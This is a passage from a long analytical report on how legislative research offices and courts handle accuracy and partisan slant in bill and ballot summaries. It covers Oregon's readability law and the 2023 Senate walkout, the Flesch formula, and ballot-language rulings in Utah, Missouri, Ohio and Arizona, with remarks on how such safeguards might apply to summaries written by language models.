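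This is a good rule because it depends on the reason for a change, not on who requests it. But it is hard to apply, because a member who wants a more favourable summary will probably present the request as new information. A public log of requests and changes would let the other party judge whether each change was justified.

One recent error at the Library did lead to a public review. From 4 to 6 August 2025, the website of the Constitution Annotated, a legal commentary prepared by CRS, failed to display the whole Constitution. News outlets and social media users noticed, and the Library's Inspector General described the episode in *CONAN Website Display Error* (2025), noting that the review did not follow government auditing standards. The error affected a famous text that anyone can compare with another copy. Far fewer people would notice a provision missing from the summary of an obscure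 bill.

### Independence and limits on advocacy

The law protects CRS analysts from some political pressure. The Librarian of Congress appoints the director of CRS after consulting a joint committee of Congress, according to the copy of the statute on LegalFix, a legal information site. CRS gives committees close support only if both the majority and minority receive it.

The law protects a CRS analyst from one angry member better than it protects the whole service from a majority, because Congress still controls its budget. After Republicans won the House in 1994, the new leadership cut CRS's staff by more than 20 per cent, according to First Branch Forecast.

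Under Washington State law, the state's bill drafters may not "advocate for or against any legislative measure". The law does not mention summary writers.

CRS also limits what its employees publish in their own time. In 2009 it fired Morris Davis, a division chief, after he criticised the Obama administration's policy on detainees in *The Wall Street Journal*. The Library's general counsel wrote that staff must avoid conduct that would undermine "the appearance of objectivity and non-partisanship", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*. By 2023 CRS was encouraging employees to publish academic articles in a private capacity, as long as this created no actual or apparent conflict of interest. It did not require them to report these articles, but would review drafts on request.

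A member who has read an analyst's attack on a policy will reasonably doubt that analyst's summary of a bill on the same policy. But banning analysts from speaking out hides their opinions without changing them. If readers knew what the analyst thought, they could look for slant in the right places.

### Error rates and tests for slant

No legislative research service appears to publish an error rate for its summaries or to test them for slant. Some have published satisfaction figures. In a 2020 Gallup survey for CRS, 95 per cent of the congressional staff who responded were very or extremely satisfied with its shorter reports. Satisfied readers may still have missed errors, and the figure doesn't cover bill summaries.

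Formal audits seem to have concentrated on work other than bill summaries. *Fiscal Year 2024*, a page from the Library of Congress' Inspector General, lists reports including an audit of the Library's office in Jakarta and a study of how often items were not on the shelf. There seems to be no equivalent study of how often bill summaries are wrong.

CRS has published a pass rate of about 3 per cent for summaries written by language models, but no pass rate for its own analysts' first drafts. The analysts would probably do far better, but without that figure it is hard to tell how strict the reviewers were or how often they disagreed. In a fair comparison, reviewers would judge a mix of human and machine drafts without knowing which were which.

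### Whether a neutral process makes a neutral summary

People who defend an official summary often point out that the writer isn't on any party's staff, that the office serves everyone, and that a colleague has checked the draft. On this view, neutrality comes from the process, and it is a mistake to look for it in the text.

Connecticut's policy on requests gives this view some support. Legislators may ask a narrow or pointed question, and staff have to answer it even if the result "may appear to support or oppose a position". A reader who saw only the answer might call it biased. The office would defend itself by saying that it would answer the other party's pointed questions in the same way.

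That defence is weaker for a bill summary, because the office chooses what to include. If a hurried nonpartisan analyst and the sponsor's press secretary each wrote summary B, word for word, readers of either version would miss the same provisions, whatever the analyst intended.

The process does affect the pattern of omissions across many summaries. The hurried analyst will probably leave out something that matters to supporters one day and to opponents another, while the press secretary will always leave out the opponents' points. To tell them apart, a checker would need many summaries of bills from both parties.

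A good process can spread slant more evenly and plausibly makes it rarer, though no office has published the results that would test that second effect. The process can't make a particular summary neutral. Checking the text of summaries isn't enough either, because readers can't tell from it which bills are still waiting for a summary.

### Which protections would work for a language model

Some of these protections are easy to copy for a language model, and others depend on the writer being a person with a job.

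| Protection for human writers | Nearest equivalent for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by subject | Giving the model the laws that the bill amends | Someone has to find the right laws |
| Equal service to both parties | The same prompt for every bill, without the sponsor's name or party | The bill's wording may still reveal its politics |
| Putting aside personal beliefs | An instruction, followed by tests on bills from both sides | The instruction alone proves nothing |
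| Review by a colleague | A human reviewer or a different model | A copy of the same model may miss the same errors |
| Date and version labels | Software that adds them automatically | Readers may ignore them |
| Corrections | Revised instructions and a new summary | The revision may change other summaries too |
| Hiring without regard to party | None, though an office can compare models before choosing one | The developer controls the training |
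| Limits on outside advocacy | None | The same model may write campaign speeches for anyone who asks |
| Statutory independence | None for the model, but a law could protect the people who write its instructions | A congressional office's own staff are partisan |

Equal treatment is easier to ensure and test with a model than with an analyst. An analyst who follows politics will often know who sponsored a bill, but an office can remove the sponsor's name before a model reads it. The office can also have the model summarize the same bill several times, or change a provision's political direction and compare the summaries. Asking twelve analysts to do this would be expensive, and they would soon guess the purpose of the test.

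Relying on one model also risks repeating the same bias across all 6,500 summaries. If the model uses one side's vocabulary slightly more often, a reviewer who reads one summary at a time might not notice. A team of twelve analysts reduces this risk because their writing habits differ, and a colleague may notice a slanted phrase that the writer thought was neutral.

The limits on outside advocacy have no close equivalent for a model because it has no private activities to regulate, but its developer may have a conflict of interest. An AI company that lobbies on a bill to regulate AI would have a stake in how its model summarised that bill. An office could send such bills to a human analyst, much as it would reassign a bill if an analyst had a conflict of interest.

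Political pressure would also shift from the writer to whoever controls the prompt. A member who wanted kinder summaries would no longer need to persuade an analyst each time, because one sentence added to the prompt could affect the summary of every bill. An office could guard against this by publishing the prompt and requiring both parties to approve any changes.

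## Recorded failures and disputes

Legislative research services don't publish error rates, so most of what outsiders know about failed summaries comes from disputes that reached the press or a court. These disputes can't show how often summaries fail, because a fault leads to a dispute only if somebody notices it and has something to gain by complaining. A bad summary of a contested bill is therefore much more likely to attract attention than an equally bad summary of a minor bill. The disputes do show how people use written rules against each other when they have a reason to.

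### Oregon's readability law and the 2023 walkout

The best-documented dispute is from Oregon. A 1979 law, found in the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Readability test for legislative digests and summaries* (2026), requires every bill summary to score at least 60 on the Flesch readability test or meet an equivalent standard on a similar test. The Flesch test rates a text by the length of its words and sentences, and a score of 60 corresponds to an eighth- or ninth-grade reading level, or about age 14.

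Legislative officials said nobody had followed the law for decades (VanderHart, 2023, *Marion County judge denies Republican effort to waylay abortion, gender-affirming health care*). Then a policy analyst for the Senate Republicans found it in the Capitol archives (Komenda, 2023, *Oregon GOP stages bill boycott, citing obscure law about reading level*).

Republicans used it against the summary of House Bill 2002, which covers abortion and gender-affirming care. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023), filed by the anti-abortion group Oregon Right to Life and two Republican legislators, reproduces the summary in full. The summary's first three sentences all begin "Modifies provisions relating to" and do not explain what the bill changes. Its most specific sentence gives the maximum penalty for a new crime of interfering with a health care facility, presumably because Oregon's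 rules require it.

The complaint gives the summary a score of 15.5. The Salem Reporter's *Republicans, Oregon Right to Life sue over abortion bill's readability* gives it 20, and an Associated Press list in Komenda's *Oregon GOP boycott* (2023) gives it 14.2. Most of the spread is probably because online calculators count syllables differently. The differences didn't matter here, but they could decide whether a summary scoring close to 60 passes.

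Representative Emily McIntire objected to the summary in the House on 1 May 2023, and Senator Suzanne Weber objected in the Senate the next day. The Democratic presiding officers ruled against them, and the majority in each chamber upheld the ruling. According to the complaint, Senate President Rob Wagner reasoned that the Senate's rule did not apply because the House had written the summary.

On 3 May, ten senators began a walkout that left the Senate without a quorum. Two of them, Dennis Linthicum and Brian Boquist, asked for excused absences, saying they were "protesting the refusal of the Senate to comply" with the readability rules, according to the Ninth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court.

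The lawsuit failed to stop the bill. The state's lawyers argued that a court could not tell legislators how to legislate, and compared the law to an internal rule they could ignore. The plaintiffs' lawyer asked what use the law was if there was no remedy for breaking it. On 4 May Judge David Leith declined to block a vote because the plaintiffs were unlikely to win, VanderHart reported. Leith added that he personally thought the summary did not meet the standard, but was "not at all sure" anyone could summarise the bill accurately and still meet it.

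The parties disagreed about how much readability had to do with the walkout. The Senate Republican leader, Knopp (2023), wrote in *Sen Knopp 5-1 Vote Explanations* that he had tested quite a few summaries and had yet to find one that complied. Democrats replied that Republicans had not complained about the summaries of bipartisan bills earlier in the session. The Associated Press scores are consistent with both claims. Two bipartisan housing bills scored 17 and 12.3, and two bills the governor had already signed scored 14.4 and 10.7. The contested gun bill had the highest score of the six, at 24.

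The deal that ended the walkout on 15 June suggests that readability was mainly a legal argument for walking out. Dake and VanderHart (2023) reported in *Oregon lawmakers make deal to end Senate walkout* that Democrats restored a parental consent rule for abortions for patients under 15, with exceptions, and dropped most of the gun bill. Democrats also promised to follow the readability law, and senators began reading out simpler summaries before considering bills. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the ten senators could not run for re-election because of their absences (Associated Press, 2024, *10 GOP state senators who staged long walkout can't run for reelection*). Two of them also failed to get an injunction in the Ninth Circuit's *Linthicum v. Wagner* (2024).

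If every summary breaks a rule and nobody checks, a bill's opponents can invoke the rule against that bill alone. The same could happen with instructions for a language model. An office that asks for a reading level its model never reaches should either enforce the requirement on every summary or delete it.

The worst fault in the summary of House Bill 2002 was omission, which the readability law did not address. The summary left out the provision Republicans objected to most, which would have let children of any age end a pregnancy without parental consent. It also didn't tell supporters that insurers would have to cover more gender-affirming care. The omissions affected both sides, so the summary was arguably neutral, but someone deciding whether to support the bill would have learned very little from it.

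The Rogue Valley Times editorial *Bill summary for abortion bill is not that complicated* disputed the complaint that the summary was difficult to read, and most of the summary's sentences are short. A legislative analyst's longer summary, *HB 2002 -1 Staff Measure Summary* (Nieubuurt, 2023), shows that a more informative account was possible. It begins with the right the bill would create and adds that people could sue a public body to enforce it.

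### The Flesch formula and the manual's example

The Flesch score is calculated from two averages:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text. Adding one word to the average sentence lowers the score by about one point, while adding one syllable to every ten words lowers it by about 8.5. Replacing long words is therefore usually the quickest way to raise a score.

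Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability scores, 2024* (2024) cautions that readability scores measure the structure of the language, not the complexity of the ideas. They don't measure truth either, so "The bill ends same-day registration" and "The bill keeps same-day registration" get the same score.

After the walkout, Oregon added a short "digest" to the top of each bill summary. The legislature's manual sets only two rules for the digest: it must have a readability score of at least 60 in Microsoft Word, and it may not be "an objectively inaccurate description of the measure". The manual exempts it from the other rules for summaries, including the bans on favourable argument, motives and probable effects. A drafter could therefore follow the manual and still write a slanted digest, though this might break the chambers' own rules, which require an impartial summary.

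One example in the manual is a bill that funds two university programmes. In the conventional summary, money goes to "the Oregon Office for Community Dispute Resolution at the University of Oregon", while in the digest it goes "to the U of O for fixing listed problems". The digest's other three sentences cover a ban on spending on another programme at "PSU" (Portland State University), money for a programme that teaches legal skills, and a start date in March 2024.

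The manual prints a score of 71.9. The digest has 46 words in four sentences, an average of 11.5 words per sentence. The syllable count depends on how one treats "PSU" and "2024". Reading them aloud gives 70 syllables and a score of about 66, while counting each as one syllable gives 64 and a score of about 77. The printed score matches a count of 67:

206.835 − 1.015 × 11.5 − 84.6 × (67 ÷ 46) = 71.9

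By a similar hand count, the conventional summary scores about zero. Much of the difference comes from names. "University of Oregon" has nine syllables and "U of O" has three, but the abbreviation is no easier for a reader who doesn't already know it.

A reader of the digest can't tell that the money is for resolving disputes. "Fixing listed problems" could mean repairing roofs, and the digest doesn't include the list. The wording probably isn't "objectively inaccurate", because resolving disputes is a way of fixing problems. The rule against inaccuracy would apply to summary A of the invented voter identification bill, which gives the wrong effective date, but not to summary B, which leaves out the provisions opponents care about.

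Omitting a provision can even raise the score. Suppose a digest of the invented bill reads, "The bill makes voters show a photo ID to vote in person. It gives a free ID card to those who lack one." It scores about 92 by hand count. Adding "It ends same-day registration" lowers the score to about 85, because "registration" is a long word. Both versions pass easily, but a drafter whose digest was close to the passing score of 60 would have a reason to omit the provision.

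Software can also get readability scores wrong. The Oregon Legislature's digest of a 2024 bill about voter information is a single 43-word sentence, printed with a score of 63.4. Calculating the score by hand gives at most about 41. The sentence uses the abbreviation "const. amends." twice, and Word most likely mistook at least one of the full stops for the end of a sentence, since counting two sentences gives a score of 63. If so, the digest passed partly because of an abbreviation that makes it harder to read.

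### What the readable digests left out

The first digests came from Wagner's office in June 2023. The Oregon Legislature's *3rd Reading Measure Digest* lists 41 digests and their scores. None scored below 60, and 17 scored between 60 and 62. Drafters probably simplified the text only until it passed. A language model told to reach 60 could do the same much faster.

Some of these digests are very good. One explains that a nurse from another state can work in Oregon for up to 90 days instead of 30, which gives both the current law and the change. Others replace a technical term with something misleading. One says a person who illegally touches someone's intimate parts can have "special treatment" as part of their punishment. The bill presumably refers to treatment for offenders, but in ordinary English "special treatment" means a favour.

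A later list, the Oregon Legislature's *3rd Reading Measure Digest* (2023), includes a digest that reads, in full, "The bill creates various energy laws and grant programs." It scores 66.1. Another digest in the list says that a bill "improves access" to drugs for reversing overdoses. Most people would probably call wider access an improvement, but a drafter could have written that more people and places may stock the drugs, as the digest's next sentence more or less does.

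On 15 June, the day of the deal, Wagner's office issued digests of the two bills at the centre of the walkout. The Oregon Legislature's *2nd and 3rd Reading Measure Digest* (2023) gives the gun bill a score of 70.1 and describes it clearly. The bill would make it illegal to own a firearm with no metal parts or no serial number, and owners would have a year to comply. By then the bill had only one main provision left, which made it easier to summarise.

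The digest of House Bill 2002 scores 60.8. It says that the bill "makes more clear ages of consent for health care services". By then the bill required parental permission before anyone under 15 could have an abortion, unless two health providers in separate practices concluded that telling the parents would harm the child. The digest omits the age and the exception, although the parties had fought over parental consent for six weeks. Its wording also resembles a statement by Wagner's office that Democrats had "clarified" the bill.

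The digest's first sentence says that the bill "gives people the right to make decisions about their own reproductive health". This closely and faithfully follows the Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill 2002* (2023), which declares a "fundamental right" to make such decisions, including to end a pregnancy. But the digest repeats the sponsors' most appealing phrase and doesn't mention abortion until its last sentence. An opponent could fairly object to it even though every statement is accurate and the score is above 60.

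Oregon still uses digests. One from 2026, reprinted in SDAO's *Legislative Bill Summary* (2026), says that a bill limits requests for new measures "to stated numbers". The digest scores 76.5 on the test. The conventional summary below it gives the limits as 25 for each member and 15 for each committee in a long session. The digest could have included both figures and still passed easily, so the drafter did not have to be vague to pass.

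Printing the digest above the conventional summary makes the digest's omissions less harmful, because readers who want the details can read on. An office that used a language model could do the same. It should check the two texts against each other as well as against the bill, since a program can detect lost details, such as a "25" that becomes "stated numbers" in the digest.

### Readability and disputed terms

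A readability test can also influence which disputed terms a writer uses. The digest of Oregon's 2025 homelessness bill uses "the homeless" where the title uses "persons experiencing homelessness". The digest scores 63.3, according to the copy on BillTrack50. Using the title's phrase instead would lower the score to about 45, and the digest would fail the test. "People without homes" would just pass, at about 60. The drafter may therefore not have meant to take a position on the phrase.

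Immigration bills raise the same problem. The table shows how the score of an invented sentence, "The bill requires the government to detain [people] accused of theft", changes when the word in brackets is replaced with each of the terms used in four accounts of the Laken Riley Act. The scores come from hand counts.

| Term | Flesch score |
|---|---|
| "aliens" | 57 |
| "non-citizens" | 50 |
| "undocumented immigrants" | 33 |
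| "non-U.S. nationals (aliens under federal law)" | 32 |

The CRS phrase has the lowest score, although it is the only one that gives readers both a plainer description and the legal term. A drafter trying to reach 60 would tend to choose the statute's word, "aliens". The formula has no political purpose, and on another subject it might favour the other side's vocabulary. But if one side's terms on a subject are consistently shorter, a rule about reading level will push every summary of that subject towards that side's terms.

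An office can keep a readability score from determining its terms by choosing them first and excluding them from the score. Instructions for a language model could include a list of approved terms and apply the readability requirement only to the other words. Someone would still have to choose the terms, and the parties might well fight over the list. But they could see the choice and argue about it openly, which is harder when the choice results from counting syllables.

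### Changing a published text after a complaint

Knopp quotes Oregon Senate Rule 13.02, which requires the office that drafts bills to prepare a corrected summary if someone points out a "material error". The office must show the changes in the same way that a bill shows amendments to existing law, so readers can see what changed and judge whether the correction was fair.

The rule doesn't define "material error." Knopp argued that failing the readability test was a material error, a reading that would have required the office to correct nearly every summary in the session. An office adopting a similar rule would do better to list what counts, such as a false statement, a missing penalty or the omission of a provision that its own reviewers had ranked as important.

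Two of the June 2023 digests, one on paramilitary activity and one on a port project, were marked "corrected", but the list of digests did not show what had changed. This fell short of the rule, although the rule may not have applied to these digests because they were supplemental. Readers could tell from the label that an earlier version contained an error, but not whether it was a misspelling or a false claim about who could be sued.

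CRS's 2012 tax report also changed after complaints. The service withdrew it and then reissued it in softer language. Unlike this research report, a bill summary has no economic findings for an office to suppress, but the problem of judging a revision made under political pressure applies to both. Readers would need both versions to tell whether the softer language removed a loaded term that should never have been there or was a concession to powerful readers.

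For a bill summary, the office could leave the original online with a note that it was under review, then publish the new version with the changes marked. Software could do this easily. If the office had used a language model, it should also publish any change to the model's instructions. Otherwise, a complaint about one summary could alter the wording of thousands of later ones without anyone outside the office knowing.

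### Missing and late summaries

The most common recorded failure is probably that a bill has no summary, as with the bills in CRS's backlog. Readers of such a bill have to work from the legal text, a sponsor's press release or another organisation's summary.

CRS gives priority to bills heading to a floor vote, regardless of party, but this can still favour the majority, which controls most of the floor schedule. Suppose, hypothetically, that each party introduces 4,000 bills, and 500 from the majority and 100 from the minority reach the floor. If analysts can write 2,000 summaries, and they cover all 600 floor bills before choosing the other 1,400 at random, they will summarise on average about 1,160 majority bills and 840 minority bills.

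| | Majority's bills | Minority's bills |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Summarised because they reach the floor | 500 | 100 |
| Summarised from the rest | 662 | 738 |
| Share with a summary | 29% | 21% |

The majority's bills are more likely to have a summary, even though the analysts treated all bills that did not reach the floor equally. If the analysts could write 6,000 summaries, about 76 per cent of the majority's bills and 74 per cent of the others would have one. Most of the gap would disappear without changing the order in which the analysts work.

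A summary may not help a bill's sponsor. A clear account of an unpopular bill may help its opponents more, and a vague bill with no summary may escape attention. But a minority-party member who wants to publicize a proposal will usually be worse off without an official summary. Bills that never reach the floor can still matter, because members use them to show what their party would do with a majority.

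Taking bills in order of introduction, or by lottery, would treat the parties more equally, but it would be worse than giving priority to floor bills because some members would have to vote on bills without summaries. It would be better to keep that priority and reserve some of the analysts' time for other bills, divided evenly between the parties. CRS could also publish the share of each party's bills that have a summary and the average delay. Outsiders could probably estimate both figures from the dates on Congress.gov, which makes this failure easier to count than most others in official summaries.

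CRS hopes that AI will help it clear the backlog. Its director told Congress that it had planned seven uses of AI for bill summaries and expected a significant increase in output, but needed money for an AI platform in the 2027 fiscal year. According to First Branch Forecast, the uses under consideration include identifying which bills are heading for the floor. That would help CRS follow its current priorities more efficiently, but might not shorten the wait for summaries of other bills.

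Having a language model summarise the backlog would reduce the wait, but it could create a different inequality. If analysts summarised floor bills and a model summarised the rest, a larger share of the minority's bills would have machine-written summaries. Any weakness in the model would then affect the minority more, even if the model treated both parties' bills the same. An office could limit this by having human reviewers check a random sample of the model's summaries of each party's bills, and by having the model draft summaries of some floor bills too.

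## Court rulings on biased or misleading official summaries

The Oregon lawsuit over House Bill 2002 was about readability, so the judge did not have to decide whether the summary was fair. Judges do have to decide that in lawsuits over ballot summaries, which people in several states can bring before the election if they object to a measure's official description. The judges' opinions quote the disputed words, set out both sides' arguments and give reasons for accepting or rejecting the description, so readers can compare the words with the measure and check the decision.

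### The legal tests

The table covers four states whose courts ruled on a ballot summary between 2023 and 2025.

| State | Who wrote the disputed text | What a challenger must show |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The Legislative Council, a body of legislators with its own staff | The analysis is not reasonably impartial |
| Missouri | The Secretary of State | The summary is "insufficient or unfair" |
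| Ohio | The Ballot Board, made up of the Secretary of State and four other members | The wording would "mislead, deceive, or defraud the voters" |
| Utah | The Senate President and the House Speaker | The wording would mislead a reasonable voter about the question |

Arizona's test is the most detailed. In *Arizona for Abortion Access v. Montenegro* (King, 2025), the state's Supreme Court said that the Council's analysis must be free of "any misleading tendency, whether of amplification, of omission, or of fallacy" and not "tinged with partisan coloring". The Council must also avoid technical terms wherever possible.

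Missouri's Secretary of State must summarize a ballot measure in no more than 100 words, using language "neither intentionally argumentative nor likely to create prejudice". In *Fitz-James v. Ashcroft* (2023), the Missouri Court of Appeals said the summary should also reflect the measure's "legal and probable effects". Oregon's drafting manual bans any account of probable effects, so a summary that followed Missouri's rule could break Oregon's.

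Ohio's test is easier for the writer to pass. In *State ex rel. Citizens Not Politicians v. Ohio Ballot Board* (2024), the Ohio Supreme Court's majority held that wording is not improper argument if it is factually accurate and concerns a subject in the measure. Utah's constitution requires the legislature to submit amendments to the voters. Hagen (2024), writing for a unanimous state Supreme Court in *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature*, reasoned that the legislature has not done this if the ballot text would mislead a reasonable voter about what the amendment does.

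Judges in all four states give the writer some leeway. Missouri puts the burden of proof on the challenger, and Arizona's judges ask only whether "reasonable minds could conclude" that the Council met the law's requirements. None of the courts asks whether someone could have written a better summary, so a summary that a court upholds has only met a minimum standard. An office that uses a language model can set a higher standard, because it can generate several drafts and compare them.

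### Utah: a false description and a missing effect

In July 2024 the Utah Supreme Court ruled that the legislature could not freely undo a government reform that voters had passed by initiative. Legislators responded in August with Amendment D, which would have let them amend or repeal any initiative. The ballot question was whether to change the constitution "to strengthen the initiative process", partly by "Clarifying the voters and legislative bodies' ability to amend laws".

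The Senate President and the House Speaker wrote this text. Nonpartisan staff attorneys had done this job until earlier that year, when the legislature reassigned it to the two leaders. The legislature also had them take over writing the voter pamphlet's analysis from the legislative research office, and dropped the requirement that the analysis be impartial.

A trial judge ordered officials not to count votes on the amendment, and the Supreme Court agreed. One separate reason was that the legislature had not published the amendment in newspapers for two months, as the constitution requires. But Hagen also examined the ballot text almost word by word. The text omitted the amendment's main effect, which was to remove constitutional limits on the legislature's power. The word "clarifying" made the omission worse because it suggested that the law would stay the same and become easier to understand.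 The reference to voters' ability to amend laws was false, since the amendment would not have affected that ability.

The legislature defended "strengthen" by pointing out that the amendment would also ban foreign influence on initiatives. Hagen accepted that someone could reasonably say the ban would strengthen the process. But the verb introduced a list of two changes and applied to both. Software that checked each list item separately could miss this kind of error, because the false claim appears only when a reader reads the opening words with the second item.

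According to the ballot text, a new statute would also "establish requirements for the legislature to follow the intent of a ballot initiative". The statute did contain such a requirement, but the amendment would have removed a stronger one that the constitution already imposed on changes to government reforms. The statutory requirement applied only during the next general session, and legislators could repeal it at any time. Someone who checked "establish" against the statute alone would find no mistake, but voters would think they were gaining protection when they were mostly losing it.

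The legislature also argued that voters could read the full amendment online, in the pamphlet and at polling places. Hagen replied that other sources can help voters with a vague ballot text but cannot make up for an inaccurate one. In 1946 the same court had upheld a county ballot that read only "Fence Yes" or "Fence No", because fencing was the only question and the county had published the ordinance. Similarly, readers may follow a link from a machine-written summary to the full bill if the summary is vague, but they have little reason to do so if it is clear and wrong.

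The leaders may have chosen "clarifying" sincerely. When they called the special session, they described the July ruling as "upending over 100 years of representative democracy", and in their view the amendment would restore the law as they had always understood it. A neutral writer could have left that argument unsettled and explained that the court had recently limited the legislature's power to change some initiatives, and that the amendment would remove those limits. Both sides could have checked those statements and found them correct.

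Arizona is stricter about omissions, at least for short measures. In a 1994 case that King describes, the state's Supreme Court held that when an initiative amends a small number of constitutional provisions, the analysis must refer to each of them. A similar rule for bills would catch summary B of the invented voter identification bill, which leaves out two of the bill's four provisions. The rule would be impractical for a bill with 200 provisions.

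### Missouri: loaded terms and the judges' replacements

Missouri's judges went further and wrote new summaries. In 2023 Anna Fitz-James, a doctor, filed six versions of an initiative to create a constitutional right to reproductive freedom, including abortion. In every summary, Secretary of State John Ashcroft warned of "dangerous, unregulated, and unrestricted abortions, from conception to live birth" and said the measure would "nullify longstanding Missouri law protecting the right to life". Judge Jon Beetem objected to 13 phrases and replaced the summaries. A three-judge panel upheld his versions with minor revisions, the St. Joseph Post (2023) reported.

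Some of Ashcroft's phrases were inaccurate. Every version of the initiative allowed some regulation, and five of the six allowed the legislature to restrict abortion late in pregnancy, with exceptions for the patient's life and health. Ashcroft argued that the exceptions would leave the state with almost no power because, for example, a dermatologist could certify that an abortion might clear up a patient's acne. The judges replied that the initiative required an abortion to be "needed" in a professional's good-faith judgment, and that Ashcroft's reading would make the power to regulate meaningless.

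That dispute was about how future courts would interpret the initiative. Missouri's judges could settle it because interpreting law is their job, but an analyst or a language model would be guessing. It is safer to give a disputed clause's rule and its exception, as Beetem did when he wrote that the state could restrict or ban abortion after viability "except to protect life or health of the woman".

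The Missouri Court of Appeals tested the phrase "right to life" by imagining a summary that accused existing law of "preventing the right to choose". The judges reasoned that such a summary would obviously be partisan, so "right to life" was partisan too. This is a small matched-pair test, a comparison of two texts that differ only in their political direction. A reviewer could do the same with any loaded term that has an opposing equivalent. "Partial-birth abortion" has no obvious equivalent, so the judges relied instead on its lack of a fixed definition and its use by partisan groups.

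The judges handled "from conception to live birth" differently. They thought Ashcroft's phrase was biased, but agreed with him that one version of the initiative, which set no time limit, would allow abortion throughout pregnancy. They faulted Beetem for leaving this out, and added to the summary that the measure would remove the state's ban "at any stage of gestation". Someone editing a model's summary should likewise reword a loaded phrase rather than delete it, because deleting it may remove a fact that one side considers decisive.

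The judges also held that the summaries were misleading because they mentioned only abortion, while the initiative also covered prenatal care, childbirth and birth control. This part of the decision is more debatable, because Beetem himself had acknowledged that the greatest immediate impact would be on abortion, and an opponent could argue that the sponsors listed the other services to make the measure more appealing. The judges answered that the right to make decisions about all reproductive care was also a central feature of the initiative.

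The appeals judges disagreed with Beetem about another provision, which banned government discrimination against people who provide or obtain reproductive care. Beetem had left it out as a minor point that might confuse voters, but they considered it central. All of these judges were trying to summarize a short text fairly, and they still ranked its provisions differently. Reviewers who score a model's coverage of a long bill should expect more disagreement.

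### Ohio: accurate statements that favour one side

Ohio's Issue 1 in 2024 would have had a 15-member citizen commission draw electoral districts. The amendment's text banned partisan gerrymandering, which usually means drawing districts to give a party an unfair advantage, but the official ballot language described the commission as "required to gerrymander" districts in favour of the two largest parties. State senator Theresa Gavarone added those words at a Ballot Board meeting, according to BG Independent News' *Ohio Supreme Court approves redistricting summary with only two small revisions*, and the board approved the text three to two.

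The majority on the Ohio Supreme Court upheld the wording because the amendment would require the commission to meet a partisan target, even if that meant dividing communities or drawing oddly shaped districts. The share of districts favouring each party would have to be within three percentage points of its share of the statewide vote. If Republicans had won 55 per cent of the two-party vote, between 52 and 58 per cent of districts would have to favour them. The majority noted that the US Supreme Court had called a similar plan a "bipartisan gerrymander".

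This is a reasonable account of how lawyers use the word, but it doesn't show how voters would understand it. Several of the dictionary definitions the majority quoted include the idea of unfairness, which it left out of its own. Both sides wanted to use the word in their favor, since the sponsors proposed to "ban" gerrymandering and the board wrote that their plan would require it. The ballot could have avoided the word by explaining that districts must match the parties' shares of the statewide vote, even if this divides counties. That would have told voters more and let them decide for themselves whether the plan was fair.

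Justice Brunner, dissenting, called the claim that the amendment would require gerrymandering "misleading, deceitful, and a fraud upon the voters", according to Court News Ohio. The majority did order some changes, which Loyola Law School's *Citizens Not Politicians v. Ohio Ballot Board* describes as a slight adjustment to the passages on judicial review and public input.

The board also told voters that nearly three-quarters of those voting had approved the existing rules. The challengers saw this as an argument that the current system was popular. The majority replied that the figure was accurate and that, at worst, its relevance might be questioned. But an accurate figure can still be used to argue for a position, as North Carolina's governor did by citing the 37 states without same-day registration.

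The board also left out facts about current law that would have helped the amendment's supporters. It warned that the amendment would "prevent a commission member from being removed" except by the other members. But the existing constitutional rules had no procedure for removing a member, so the amendment would have added one. The majority held that the omission did not matter because Ohio's ballot language need not describe current law. Utah's judges reasoned almost the opposite way when they objected to the word "establish", holding that voters could not understand the change without knowing what they already had.

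In earlier Arizona cases, which King reviews, judges also took context more seriously. In 2013 the state's Supreme Court rejected an analysis that repeatedly called a measure a "tax increase" without explaining that the new tax would equal an existing temporary tax and begin only when that one expired. The same analysis criticised the measure for failing to define "resident", although the measure left many other terms undefined too. In a case from 2000, the Council opened its analysis by describing local governments' existing power over land use as "extensive". The judges saw this as an attempt to persuade readers that the measure was unnecessary.

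Summary C of the invented voter identification bill would probably pass Ohio's test, because each statement is accurate and concerns the bill. Its phrases "strips away" and "a mere" would be much harder to defend in Missouri or Arizona. Instructing a language model to include only accurate, relevant statements would be about as permissive as Ohio's test.

The challengers in Ohio also compared the disputed text with the board's more neutral description of a 2015 marijuana measure. The court's majority refused to consider the board's past practice. That may make sense for a judge who has to rule on one text, but an office checking a model's summaries should routinely compare them with the model's summaries of other bills. If summaries mention the popularity of current law only when a bill from one party would change it, that pattern is good evidence of slant even if every figure is correct.

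### Arizona: copying the law's own words

In 2024 Arizona voters considered a constitutional right to abortion. The Legislative Council's analysis began by saying that current law prohibited most abortions when "the probable gestational age of the unborn human being" was more than 15 weeks. The campaign for the measure wanted "fetus" instead. Axios (2024) reported that the Republican-controlled Council wrote the description, but King notes that the phrase was already in the staff's draft. Leaving the drafting to staff, as Utah used to do, would therefore not have prevented this dispute.

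In *Arizona for Abortion Access v. Toma* (2024), Judge Christopher Whitten of the Maricopa County Superior Court ordered the Council to replace the phrase. He called it "packed with emotional and partisan meaning" and observed that nothing requires legislators to use neutral words in a statute. Three weeks later the Arizona Supreme Court reversed his decision in a short order, with two justices dissenting. King's full explanation followed in April 2025, after voters had approved the measure.

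King defended the phrase mainly as accurate. The statute used "unborn human being" and the proposed amendment used "fetus", so the Council described each in its own terms. This let voters see how the law's language would change, which might matter to some of them. The two sides had agreed in court that supporters of abortion rights generally say "fetus", so switching to it would have favored the measure. "Fetus" is also a technical term, which the Council is supposed to avoid. King also doubted that judges could consistently decide which words were too emotional for voters to read.

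Chief Justice Timmer, dissenting, replied that if statutory words were always acceptable, "impartial" would mean whatever a majority of legislators had voted for. If the statute had said "sweet, innocent baby", copying the phrase would have been accurate, but few people would call it impartial. Timmer argued that legislators are free to write their values into a statute, but the Council has a separate legal duty to be neutral. The disputed phrase also appeared in the first sentence, where it could turn readers against the measure before they knew what it did.

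King rejected the comparison with "sweet, innocent baby" because nobody disputed that a human fetus is unborn and belongs to the human species. That shows the statutory phrase is accurate, but not that it is neutral. King also declined to adopt a general rule that statutory language is always impartial. Justice Montgomery, who agreed with the result, came closer to accepting such a rule and wrote that accurately quoting even "sweet innocent baby" would not by itself make an analysis partial.

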